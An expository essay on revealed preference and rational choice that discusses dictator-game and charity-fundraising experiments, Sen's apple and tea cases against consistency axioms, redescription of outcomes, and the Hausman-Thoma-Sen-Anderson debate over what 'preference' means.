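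Different motives can also lead to the same choice in everyday decisions that involve no one else. Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home. He rates the nuisance of carrying it at 1 and getting caught in the rain without it at L, and he thinks the probability of rain is p. He leaves the umbrella behind when pL < 1. He might think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet (p = 0.1, L = 5), or think rain is as likely as not but hardly mind getting wet (p = 0.5, L = 1). In both cases the expected loss is 0.5, so he leaves the umbrella at home.

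Watching him for longer won't show which description is true if his belief about the chance of rain stays the same. Under either description, if he buys a lighter umbrella, he will start to carry it once the nuisance falls below 0.5. His choices reveal only the product of his belief and his desire. But the two descriptions can lead to different choices when his beliefs change. If he hears a forecast with a 90% chance of rain and believes it, the man who hates getting wet now expects to lose 4.5 and takes the umbrella, while the man who hardly minds expects to lose 0.9 and still leaves it at home.

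Economists usually get round this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. If it rains on one in ten days like this one, they set p at 0.1 and use it to work out L. If a man believes the chance is 0.5, they will conclude that he dislikes rain five times as much as he does. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, thinks such assumptions are often wildly implausible. Economists have limited data and no certain way to generalise from it, so they often can't work out the true probabilities, and other people who try to do so face the same problems.

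Manski's main example is the decision to go to college. Economists assume that young people compare what they expect to earn with and without a degree, but studies have made very different assumptions about those expectations. Richard Freeman supposed in 1971 that a student expects the average income of an earlier group of students who chose the same subject. In 1979 Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen supposed that young people know how incomes depend on ability. Manski showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they think about future earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

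Manski also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. But a selfish player will also offer half if he thinks a lower offer is too risky. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, who differ in what they want and in what they expect. With 12 dollars to divide, the offers come out like this:

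| What the proposer thinks about acceptance | Wants only his own money | Wants a high product of the two payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The chance rises from one half at an offer of nothing to certainty at 6 dollars | 3 | 6 |
| The chance rises from zero at an offer of nothing to certainty at 6 dollars | 6 | 6 |
| The chance rises from zero at an offer of nothing to certainty at 12 dollars | 6 | 8 |

Wanting a high product is a strong form of fairness, because the product is zero if either player gets nothing. But four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish. Under the beliefs Manski gives the selfish man in the middle row, an offer of 4 dollars has a 50% chance of acceptance, so he would keep 4 dollars on average. If he offers 6, he keeps 6 for certain.

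Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities. Since the early 1990s, economists have used surveys to ask such questions about losing a job, being a victim of crime, future income and much else. If the man with the umbrella says that the chance of rain is 10%, and we know that he starts to carry an umbrella when the nuisance falls below 0.5, then L must be 5. This inference requires that his answer fairly reflect what he believes. Manski accepts that some people's beliefs may be too vague for a single number, and suggests letting them give a range.

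A question about Karl would distinguish a Rosa who trusts him from one who cares more about loyalty, but it would not distinguish either from one who follows a rule. Beliefs and motives are also related. Players in prisoner's dilemma experiments tend to expect others to behave as they do, so loyal players are often trusting too.

### Choosing not to know

Like the detective, experimenters can sometimes change the situation so that one motive leads to a different choice. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, did this with a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both players get. In their basic version, the dictator chose between option A, with 6 dollars for herself and 1 for the other player, and option B, with 5 dollars each. 74% of dictators gave up a dollar and chose B.

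In another version, a coin toss had settled in advance which of two sets of payoffs applied.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | 6 for the dictator, 1 for the other | 5 for each |
| Interests agree | 6 for the dictator, 5 for the other | 5 for the dictator, 1 for the other |

The dictator always got a dollar more from A. She couldn't see what the other person would get, but she could find out for free by clicking a button. About half of the dictators didn't click. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose B. Everyone who hadn't clicked chose A, and three quarters of those who had clicked chose B.

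The arithmetic from the prisoner's dilemma shows why this is a problem for the idea that dictators shared because they cared about the other person. Suppose a dictator values an outcome at her own payoff plus w times the other's. In the basic version, she chooses B if 5 + 5w > 6 + w, or w > 1/4. In the hidden version, if she doesn't look, her best option is A, worth 6 + 3w on average. If she looks, she can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they agree, which is worth 5.5 + 5w on average. Looking is better if w > 1/4, the same condition as before. So everyone who shared in the basic version out of concern for the other person should also have clicked the button, and sharing should have stayed near 74%.

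Dana and colleagues concluded that many people share in the basic version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others. But people might also avoid looking because a click takes a little effort and time, or because they feel less guilty about harm they cause by doing nothing. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested these explanations with 54 students at Emory University, half of them dictators. Each dictator had to open one of two folders, only one of which showed the other person's payoffs, so looking took no more effort than not looking. Although the sample was very small, the share who chose B fell sharply, from 78% in the open version to 22% when interests conflicted in the hidden one. In the hidden version, 53% chose not to look.

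Larson and Capra also arranged the payments so that neither the other players nor the experimenters could know who had chosen what. This makes fear of the experimenter's disapproval an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. But it doesn't show that the dictators were protecting their opinion of themselves, since recipients could still think badly of whoever had sent the money. Recipients couldn't tell whether the dictator had looked, which Larson and Capra suggest may have made it easier for dictators who did look to be selfish.

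A rule would fit these results too. Someone who believes that she shouldn't knowingly enrich herself at another person's expense will share in the open version, but in the hidden version she can leave the button unpressed without breaking her rule. She may hold this rule sincerely, even if we think it a poor one. The figures also don't show that concern for others is rare. More than a third still chose B when interests conflicted in the original hidden version. How many people look depends a good deal on how the experimenter presents the choice, and in some later versions most of them did. A few choices in the original experiment fit none of these motives. Of the dictators who looked and found that interests agreed, 10% chose B, which cost them a dollar and the other person four dollars.

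### A flyer on the door

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, applied the same approach to door-to-door fundraising. Some people give to a charity collector because they like to give. Others would rather not give, but dislike refusing someone face to face. Both give when asked, but they should behave differently if they know the collector is coming. Someone who likes to give will try to be at home, or send a cheque if she can't be, while someone who dislikes refusing will go out or not answer the door.

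Between April and October 2008, the researchers sent collectors to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. They collected for a well-known local children's hospital or for a charity in another state that most people there had never heard of. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, with the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box that they could tick if they didn't want the visit. These are the approximate results:

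| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| Gave to the hospital | 7% | no clear fall | 5% |
| Gave to the out-of-state charity | 5% | no clear fall | 3% |

On average, then, people avoided the collector when they could. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, and DellaVigna and colleagues suggest this is because keen givers stayed in while reluctant ones stayed away, so the two effects cancelled out. Giving fell when people could avoid the visit by ticking a box. Almost all of the fall was in donations of 10 dollars or less, which people are most likely to make just to get the collector off the doorstep. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by post or online.

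The researchers then estimated how much people dislike refusing. In their model, a donor's utility has three parts: what she can still buy for herself, the satisfaction she gets from giving, and a cost of social pressure. If g is her donation and gₛ is the smallest amount that feels acceptable, then for g below gₛ the cost is

s(g) = S(gₛ − g),

where S measures how strong the pressure is. The cost is highest if she gives nothing, and it disappears once she gives gₛ or isn't at home.

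To estimate the cost of saying no in dollars, the researchers also had to know how easily people change their plans to be home or away. They offered another 11,900 households $0, $5 or $10 to take a survey of five or ten minutes, and counted how many were home. Combining the two experiments, they estimated the cost of saying no at about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the other charity. They also estimated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the collector. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off, while the hospital gained only 24 cents after costs.

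This is a measured case of the gap Sen described between choice and welfare. A woman who gives 5 dollars on her doorstep has chosen to give, but the visit may still have made her worse off. Her choices are consistent if she would rather give than refuse but would most prefer not to be asked. A charity can't take her donation as proof that she was glad to help, because it shows only what she chose once she had been asked.

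DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. The flyer may have made the charity look less serious, but that should have reduced large donations as well as small ones. People may have wanted to help but disliked spending time with a collector, but then some of them should have given by post. Or people may give to convince themselves or others that they are generous, and feel that being out when the collector calls doesn't count against them. This explanation is harder to dismiss, but the researchers point out that 12% of the households given an opt-out box ticked it, even though a tick is also a refusal that the collector, and perhaps the neighbours, can see.

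The three economists designed the experiment to separate liking to give from social pressure, but it can't distinguish between different reasons for liking to give. A donor may want sick children to get treatment, enjoy the feeling of having helped, or want the prestige. The results also concern only one extra request at the door. Many of the same households probably gave to other charities that year, perhaps for better reasons. In a 2012 summary on Oxford University Press's blog, the economists wrote that they expected similar results for telephone appeals and charity banquets, but less so for letters, which are easier to ignore.

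"Social pressure" may cover several motives. A man may tick the box because he fears the collector's disapproval, or because he has a rule never to refuse anyone who asks for help and wants fewer people to ask. Or he may tick it because hearing about sick children upsets him for the rest of the evening, which in Sen's terms is sympathy.

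## Can choices be called consistent without knowing the reasons for them?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) denied that there is any test of rationality that needs no knowledge of a person's motives, and called the idea behind such a test "essentially confused". The weak axiom seems to offer one because it only compares what a person picks from different menus. An economist could use it to check whether Rosa's choices fit together without knowing why she stays silent.

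### The last apple

A guest at a dinner party can take the last apple in the basket, y, or go without. She would like the apple but goes without because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the basket had held a second apple, z, she would have taken y.

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| go without, apple y | go without |
| go without, apple y, apple z | apple y |

In the first row she goes without when she could have had y. Under the weak axiom, she should then never pick y from a menu that also lets her go without, but she does so in the second row. No fixed ranking can produce both choices, because she would have to rank going without above y in the first row and below it in the second.

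Her choices also break a weaker condition, which economists call property α or Chernoff's condition. If she picks an option from a large menu, she must still pick it from any smaller menu that keeps it. In symbols, where every option in B is also in A:

if c(A) = x and x belongs to B, then c(B) = x.

A guest takes y when the host also offers z, but stops taking y when the host removes z, which she wasn't going to eat. Her choices violate the principle that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. That principle looks hard to reject, since the fastest runner in a school is also the fastest in her own class.

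The guest knows what she wants, though. On both occasions she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one. The second apple matters to her because it leaves one for somebody else. She could explain both choices in a sentence and would make them again.

A clearer example is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices are numbered from smallest to largest, she takes slice 1 when offered 1 and 2, slice 2 when offered 1 to 3, and slice 3 when offered 1 to 4. Anyone who knows her rule can predict her choice from any plate. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points out that she repeatedly violates α even though her behaviour is strikingly regular.

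### An invitation to tea

A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's cases, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She breaks α too, because she picks staying at home from the three options but not when the only options are tea and staying at home. She doesn't want cocaine, but the offer changes what she believes about her host.

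Suppose, with invented numbers, that tea in a drug-free house is worth 10 to her, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 0. She accepts the tea if she thinks the chance of a drug-free house is above 60%. She might put that chance at 95% before she is offered cocaine and at zero afterwards, so she would switch from accepting the tea to declining it even though her values stay the same.

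Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish instead of steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails, and the diner changes his order to steak, because he thinks only good restaurants serve such things and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate the tea and steak cases from the apple case by asking whether the person's concern can be described without mentioning the menu. The woman doesn't want to spend her afternoon with drug users, and the diner wants a well-cooked steak. Neither concern refers to the menu, which only gives them information. If a friend had told the woman about the cocaine beforehand, she would have stayed at home. But nobody can explain what "the last apple"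 means without referring to what else is in the basket.

Baccelli thinks this makes the tea case weak evidence against α. If the woman hears about the cocaine first, and her host then withdraws it and offers only tea, she will still stay at home, because withdrawing the offer doesn't change what she has learned about him. Her choices then satisfy α. A choice function covers a set of menus in no particular order, so Baccelli argues that it should describe what she would choose once she had learned everything she could from the menus. He admits that this approach has a limitation, because it treats all the menus as clues to one real situation, while someone could treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation with a different host. The apple case doesn't depend on this dispute, because the guest behaves the same way whichever basket she sees first.

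### One record, two guests

Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent "without referring to something external to choice behavior", such as objectives, values or norms. If a guest goes without an apple one evening and takes one on another, those choices contradict each other only if we add a claim about what the guest was trying to do. Two statements, by contrast, can contradict each other on their own.

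Baccelli supports this conclusion by imagining a twin for each of Sen's characters. The apple guest's twin has the same beliefs and makes the same choices, but she doesn't care about manners and only wants as much fruit as she can get. Going without is a mistake by her own standards, so her two choices really are inconsistent. Since the guest and her twin share the same choices and beliefs, the difference between them must lie in what they care about.

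Conversely, choices can be consistent but mistaken. Suppose a man wants the best hospital but reads the league table upside down, so he picks the worst one from every list. He never violates α or the weak axiom, because he always picks the top option in a fixed ranking, even though that ranking is the reverse of the one he means to follow.

Sen's argument leaves some use for the consistency conditions. A shopper who only wants the best basket she can afford should satisfy them, but the economist has to know, or assume, that this is what she wants. Sen also applied the argument to groups. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings into a social choice can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Sen extended the theorem so that it no longer requires society's choices to be internally consistent.

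### Describing the options more fully

Defenders of the consistency conditions usually reply that the economist has described the options badly. The guest isn't choosing between an apple and no apple. On one evening she can take the last apple, and on the other she can take an apple and leave one behind. Her ranking is then

an apple that leaves another ≻ going without ≻ the last apple,

and she picks the highest available option both times.

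This is a sensible description of the guest, but the method needs a limit. The voter picked the tax cut when schools and debt repayment were also on the ballot, but picked schools when debt repayment was removed. An economist could treat "the tax cut on a three-way ballot" and "the tax cut on a two-way ballot" as different options. If he does this for every option on every menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so there are no choices to compare under α or the weak axiom. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that it is then logically impossible to violate the conditions, so even a voter who chose by rolling a die would satisfy them.

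So someone has to decide when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another. According to Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, choice theorists have no systematic way to do this and rely on intuition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that taking y from one menu should count as the same option as taking y from another unless the two differ in a feature relevant to the chooser's criterion. For the apple guest, that feature is whether another apple is left. Adding a pear to a basket with two apples doesn't change that. If she takes an apple when the pear is there and takes nothing when it isn't, she violates α even under the new description.

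The condition can therefore still fail, but only because the economist knew which feature mattered, and he didn't learn that from α. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that Sen's argument still holds for this reason. Their method allows for the guest's choices, but it doesn't show that anyone could have judged whether they were consistent from the record alone.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and list separately what the person may not choose from particular menus. For the guest, the list has one entry: taking y when the only alternative is to go without. Her choice has to be at least as good as every permitted option, but it need not be as good as the forbidden ones. When she goes without, she reveals nothing about how much she likes apples, because she had only one permitted option. When there are two apples she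 takes one, which shows that she ranks an apple above going without, as she would tell us herself.

But the list must be based on something other than her choices. An economist who wrote it after seeing them could forbid everything she had turned down, and her choices would then count as consistent whatever they were.

### How much a redescription explains

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine several rules that philosophers have proposed to limit redescription. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objected that a reason which would make the choices rational may not be this person's reason. The guest may have gone without because she misread the situation, in which case politeness does not make her choices rational. The alternative is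 to treat two outcomes as different only if the person actually prefers one of them. Baccelli and Mongin think this rule is better, though harder to apply, because someone has to find out what she prefers. Asking her may be enough in simple cases like Sen's. If asking is impractical and the reason is fairly obvious, they would allow a charitable guess.

Baccelli and Mongin also complain that redescriptions often keep an axiom from being violated without making it explain anything. They would like the axiom, together with the guest's other preferences, to imply her choice instead of merely allowing it. In Bossert and Suzumura's version of the apple case, α applies only to permitted options. Taking y is forbidden when y is the last apple, so α doesn't restrict the guest's choice there. The prediction that she will go without comes from the norm alone.

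The complaint seems too harsh in the cake example. If we describe the slices by rank, the small plate holds the largest and second-largest slices, and the bigger plate holds those two and the smallest. The guest takes the second-largest from the bigger plate, so α requires her to take the second-largest from the small one, and she does. Baccelli and Mongin mention this redescription and say that it leaves no menus to compare, but the bigger plate's menu clearly contains the small plate's. In his earlier article, Baccelli had accepted that ranks allow a real test of α. Even so, nobody could have chosen this description without knowing that she cares about a slice's rank and not its weight.

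Redescription can also fail outright. In a famous problem of Maurice Allais, a person first chooses between two options, with prizes in millions of francs:

- 100 for certain
- a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing

In Allais's example, a person first chooses between a certain 100 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. But anyone who maximises expected utility must compare 0.11u(100) with 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) both times, so she can't switch from the safer option to the riskier one. Some philosophers reply that winning nothing in the first gamble is a different outcome, "nothing, with regret", because she has given up a certain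 fortune.

Baccelli and Mongin's most important objection is that people who redescribe outcomes like this usually ignore the methods and results of decision theory. They therefore test the idea with an actual theory of regret. Suppose a numbered ball drawn from an urn of 100 decides the prizes. The safer option pays 100 on balls 1 to 11, while the gamble pays 500 on balls 1 to 10 and nothing on ball 11. The other 89 balls pay the same in both options. A person feels regret when the other option would have paid more on the same ball. These comparisons are identical in Allais's two problems, so the theory predicts that she will choose the same way in both. If she feels disappointment instead, she compares her prize with what the same gamble would have paid on other balls. A theory of disappointment can produce Allais's choices, but it violates the axiom that the philosophers wanted to protect.

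### Who does the choosing

Sen returned to these problems in his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. His best-known example there is a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to take it himself and sits on a worse one. The chairs and the other guests are the same in both cases, but where he is willing to sit depends on who does the choosing.

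Sen suggested that the guest may want a reputation for generosity, think it wrong to grab the best seat, feel embarrassed if he did, or just be following a convention. The guest may still be maximising something if he ranks results by how they come about as well as by the results themselves. Sen called the final seating a culmination outcome, and the seating together with how it came about a comprehensive outcome.

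The menu can matter in a similar way. Baccelli discusses a case from the same article in which a reader in an authoritarian country can choose between the official newspaper, a dissident one and no newspaper. She reads the official one. If the government bans the dissident paper, she reads nothing, because she doesn't want anyone to choose for her. Baccelli suggests that her real concern is which menu she has. Given a choice of menus, she would always take the one with both papers, and those choices satisfy α.

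Sen also asked whether a constraint that people impose on themselves is just another preference. Let S be the menu and K(S) the part of it that a person allows herself to choose from. She picks the best option in K(S) by her ordinary ranking. An economist can always get the same choices from a different ranking that puts everything in K(S) above everything else on the menu. For the apple guest, this ranking has to change with the menu, putting going without above apple y when there is one apple and below it when there are two.

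Sen accepted this formal equivalence but thought it left out something important about the behaviour. Suppose the host puts the last apple on the guest's plate. According to the new ranking, she would rather have gone without. But if she had left the apple only because taking it would be rude, she will be pleased. Anyone who used the ranking to judge her welfare would then be wrong, even though it correctly predicts all her choices from the basket.

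For some people, though, a preference is the better description. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a man who hasn't eaten a mango for five years. He would take the last mango in the bowl, but he would never take the last pear. If we treat his manners as a strict prohibition, he breaks it. He seems to weigh good manners against his longing for a mango, and a ranking can represent that.

### Putting the reasons into the model

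Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, build the chooser's reasons into their theory. In their model, people choose between options because of the options' properties. Some properties, such as being big, belong to the option itself. Others, such as not being the last fruit of its kind, also depend on the menu. The model describes a person by which properties she cares about in each situation and how she ranks bundles of properties.

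Formally, let P(x, K) be all the properties that option x has in situation K, and M(K) the properties that matter to her there. She then sees x as the bundle

P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

which contains the properties on both lists, and picks the option whose bundle she ranks highest.

Three of their characters choose fruit. Bonnie cares only about size. Pauline cares about size and politeness, and ranks any polite choice above any rude one. William has Pauline's ranking, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness. Here are their choices from three baskets:

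| Basket | Bonnie | Pauline | William |
|---|---|---|---|
| two small apples, one big banana | banana | apple | apple |
| two small apples, two big bananas | banana | banana | banana |
| two small apples, one big banana, one small chocolate-covered pear | banana | apple | banana |

Bonnie satisfies α, while Pauline and William violate it. Their violations look alike in the standard theory, but the model distinguishes them. Pauline always cares about the same properties, one of which depends on the basket, whereas William starts caring about different properties when someone brings in chocolate.

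Dietrich and List consider the objection that economists could keep the old theory by defining the options as bundles of properties. They reply that an observer can't describe the options this way before studying a person's choices, because he doesn't yet know which properties matter to her. It is also useful to say that a slice of cake is the same slice on two plates, even if taking it is polite from only one of them.

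The model needs a limited list of properties for the same reason that redescription needs a limit. If the list includes "being this banana in this basket", the model fits every possible record of choices, so it explains none of them. With a short list, some records don't fit. For example, if Pauline always takes the left-hand one of two equally small apples when both choices are polite, size, politeness and chocolate can't explain her choice. Dietrich and List point out that the standard theory depends on a similar assumption, which economists make, often without noticing, when they decide what counts as an option.

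Even with a fixed list, more than one set of reasons can fit the same choices. William may be weak-willed, or he may have a stable but unusual idea of etiquette, in which politeness about fruit isn't required when there is chocolate on the table. Taking the banana is a lapse on the first account and follows his rule on the second, and both accounts fit all three rows. Dietrich and List suggest choosing the simpler account, or looking for evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. They suspect that people know better what they care about in a given situation than what made them care about it. William could probably tell us that he took the banana because it was big, but he may not know that the chocolate affected his choice.

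## Should there be one concept of preference or several?

Ines works in a bakery. She has promised a colleague, Tomas, to take his Sunday shift so that he can play in a chess tournament, although she thinks chess is a silly way to spend a Sunday. The shift pays 100 euros. On Friday a caterer offers her 400 euros for the same day. She turns him down and works the shift, earning 300 euros less than she could have.

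The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would say that Ines, the invented worker, preferred the shift, because she chose it. Daniel Hausman would say that she preferred it if she ranked it first after taking everything into account. Sen would ask which of her rankings "preferred" refers to, and Elizabeth Anderson would add that Ines may not have acted on a preference of her own.

### Predicting choices without motives

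Gul and Pesendorfer wrote *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) against colleagues who wanted to rebuild economics on brain research. They argued that an economic model consists only of claims about choices, so no brain scan could refute it. In their view, economists want to know what people will do when prices, incomes or rules change, and for that they can leave motives to psychologists.

This works well in simple cases. Suppose Ines has kept promised shifts when doing so cost her 50, 120 and 300 euros, and has broken one promise that would have cost her 700 to keep. An economist can predict that she will keep a promise that costs 200 and break one that costs 900. He doesn't need to know whether she is loyal, proud or afraid of Tomas's temper.

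Ken Binmore also treats utility as a description of choices. Lehtinen quotes him as calling it nonsense to say that a player chooses an option because its utility is greater. On Binmore's view, the economist assigns the option greater utility because he was told the player would choose it, so "Ines took the shift because it had more utility for her" doesn't explain her choice.

Binmore accepts that this limits what a utility function can do. About half of inexperienced players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They may care about each other, or they may be unconsciously following a social norm that suits people who meet repeatedly. Either explanation fits their choices. But players change their behaviour markedly with experience, so a function fitted to a beginner's choices will not predict her later ones. Binmore cites this change against economists who attribute concern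 for others to the players. An economist might still want to know the motive, since someone who knew that the beginners were following a norm could have expected the change. Lehtinen points out that an unconscious norm is just as psychological as concern for others.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that the term "revealed preference theory" covers several things. One is a set of methods for fitting utility functions to choices, which economists use to predict choices from menus they haven't observed. Another is the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices. A third, which Beck attacks, is the claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this third claim behaviourism. They defend the opposite view, mentalism, which holds that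 preferences are as real as the electrons that physicists can't observe directly.

The usual argument against behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what he will choose to eat.

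Thoma herself argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that behaviourists can deal with this by accepting only a limited mentalism about a person's options. The economist describes the options as Sam sees them, and so says that Sam chose a spoonful of avocado, but still treats Sam's preference as a pattern in such choices.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, finds the result awkward. Vincent goes to the Pizzeria Bella Napoli because he likes it best. Tony likes the Vesuvio better but goes to the Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that the Vesuvio is closed. On Thoma's account, the two men have made different choices, though nobody could tell this by watching them. Likewise, if the caterer's message went to Ines's spam folder, she never turned down 400 euros, and the economist has to find out what she knew before he can write down her menu.

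If Ines's preference for the shift is only the fact that she chooses it, the preference can't have caused her choice. Beck thinks this matters because economists use preferences to explain why people act as they do.

Thoma sees advantages in leaving the mind out of the concept of preference. Economists can keep their subject separate from psychology, they don't have to rely on any particular theory of how people decide, and their models apply however the decision comes about. Beck replies that mentalists can have these advantages too, if they define a preference by its causes and effects. We know what a thermostat does without knowing whether it has a metal strip or a chip inside, and an economist can treat Ines's preference in the same way.

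In her later *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) says economists should first attribute whatever preferences best capture the pattern of someone's choices, and then ask which states of mind explain that pattern. Her proposal is sensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that choices are all there is to know.

Choices alone may not tell an economist what to recommend. Suppose the bakery's manager is wondering whether to let staff send a substitute when they can't work a shift they have promised to take. Ines has never had this option, and her past choices don't show whether she would use it or whether the promise made her worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer measure welfare by choice, but they do so to assess institutions and don't aim to improve anyone's decisions. On this measure, "She is better off with the shift" means only that she would choose it, which doesn't help a manager who is worried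 about Ines's rent.

### One ranking that includes everything

In ordinary conversation Ines might say, "I'd prefer the catering job, but I promised," treating her preference as separate from her promise. Hausman wants economists to use "preference" for an all-things-considered ranking that already includes the promise, so in his sense Ines prefers the shift she promised to work.

His argument starts from the way economists predict choices, by combining people's preferences with their beliefs and the limits on what they can do. If Ines's ranking left out her promise, economists would predict that she takes the 400 euros. So the ranking has to include everything that bears on her choice, apart from her beliefs and those limits. It needn't be wise or careful. Hausman allows that part of it may rest on a whim and change when the person thinks again.

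He also thinks such rankings cover far more than anyone could choose. Most people would rather the twenty-second century were peaceful than violent, but they will never be offered that choice, so if preferences were choices, they would have no preference about it.

Hausman's other case comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she decides whether to accept. Lehtinen assigns Darcy a value of 3 for marriage, 2 for not proposing and 1 for a refusal. Darcy would rather be accepted than refused, but he can't choose between the two because that decision is Elizabeth's.

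Yet nobody can explain what he does without this preference. If p is the probability he gives to her accepting, a proposal is worth

3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

to him on average, so he proposes only if p is more than one half. A Darcy who keeps quiet may be in love and pessimistic, or he may not want to marry her at all. When news reaches him that gives him hope, the first man proposes and the second doesn't. An economist who knew only that Darcy had kept quiet couldn't predict this.

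A behaviourist may say that preferences are the choices people would make if they could. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. For example, he has never had to decide between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Anyone who says Hausman would take the toast is making a prediction, which relies on his being disposed now to take it if he came to believe he had the choice. Hausman says that such a disposition, which depends on a belief, is already a preference in the mind.

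In Hausman's account, motives still matter as causes of the ranking. Suppose the manager does allow substitutes. A substitute would take the shift's 100 euros and want another 50 from Ines, so she could do the catering job and keep 350. If she promised because she wanted Tomas to have his Sunday, she will send the substitute. If she thinks she must keep her promise in person, she will still work the shift. Both motives put the shift above the catering job when there is no substitute, so the economist has to ask about her reasons to predict what she will do under the new rule. If her reason was Tomas's Sunday, he can also tell the manager that the rule would help her.

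Hausman admits that nobody really has a ranking like this. Whether a man wants one scoop of ice cream or two depends on what he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and how likely the second scoop is to drip on his suit. A ranking that never changed with the circumstances would have to compare complete states of the world. Hausman calls this an idealisation, and a harmless one when the circumstances left out don't matter to the choice.

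Thoma thinks the difficulty is more serious. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. An economist can make the two choices consistent by saying that she prefers coffee to tea on days without a meeting, and tea to coffee on days with one. But the woman may never have made those comparisons. She likes coffee, and on the second day she also wanted to stay calm. Thoma expects the best explanations to rely mostly on partial evaluations like these, each about one aspect of an option, rather than on a total ranking. She makes this point in defence of revealed preference, but it also suits Sen, who wants to keep the partial rankings in view.

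### Several rankings

With the substitute available, Ines has three options. Here is how she might rank them from three points of view.

| Point of view | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own income | let Tomas down (400 euros) | send a substitute (350) | work the shift (100) |
| Tomas's Sunday | work the shift or send a substitute | | let Tomas down |
| Keeping her word in person | work the shift | send a substitute | let Tomas down |

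If she works the shift anyway, her all-things-considered ranking may look exactly like the bottom row. Someone given only that ranking can't see that she gave anything up, or that she can't pay her rent. Another woman with the same ranking may have a rich husband and dislike catering, so she loses nothing by keeping her word. Sen objects that the single word "preference" makes these two women look alike.

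Hausman can also describe the difference between the two women, by saying that Ines's partial rankings conflict and the other woman's don't. But he objects to calling all of these rankings preferences. He thinks Sen is wrong that economists mainly use "preference" to mean either choice or being better off, and he denies that preferring something implies believing it to be better for oneself. He also thinks that having several concepts of preference would spoil a useful feature of economic models, which is that beliefs, preferences and constraints together determine what a person does.

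Hausman has the better case on prediction. Three conflicting rankings don't yield a prediction without an account of how Ines combines them, and Sen has no general theory of how people do this. An economist who writes down one final ranking and then studies what shapes it at least has something to test.

Sen's way of talking is safer for giving advice. A manager who hears that Ines "prefers" a shift that pays 100 euros to a job that pays 400 may well conclude that she is happy with the arrangement. Hausman himself warns against this mistake, but the word "prefers" makes it easy to make. If the manager hears instead that Ines ranks the shift last for her own income and first for keeping her word, he can see that she might be grateful for a way out of the promise without breaking it, such as a rota that lets Tomas swap with somebody else.

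### What should we do?

So far, everyone has assumed that Ines compares her options and takes the one she ranks highest. Anderson questioned this in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of Preference* (2001), a comment on Sen's work. She argued that what Sen calls commitment often comes from thinking as a member of a group. Someone thinking this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and acts on a principle that the group could adopt together.

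In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who asks "What should I do?" will confess. If both prisoners ask "What should we do?", they compare joint plans and choose the one in which both stay silent. Each only has to see herself as one of a pair with a decision to make, without caring more about the other than before. Anderson therefore thinks people have to settle who they are acting as before they can say which principle of choice is rational for them.

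Suppose the bakery's staff have always covered for one another. Ines may reason that if everyone dropped a promised shift whenever a better offer came along, no one could plan a free Sunday. She concludes that "we" keep our promises, and goes to work. She doesn't ask how much Tomas's tournament matters to her, or how much she would mind disappointing him.

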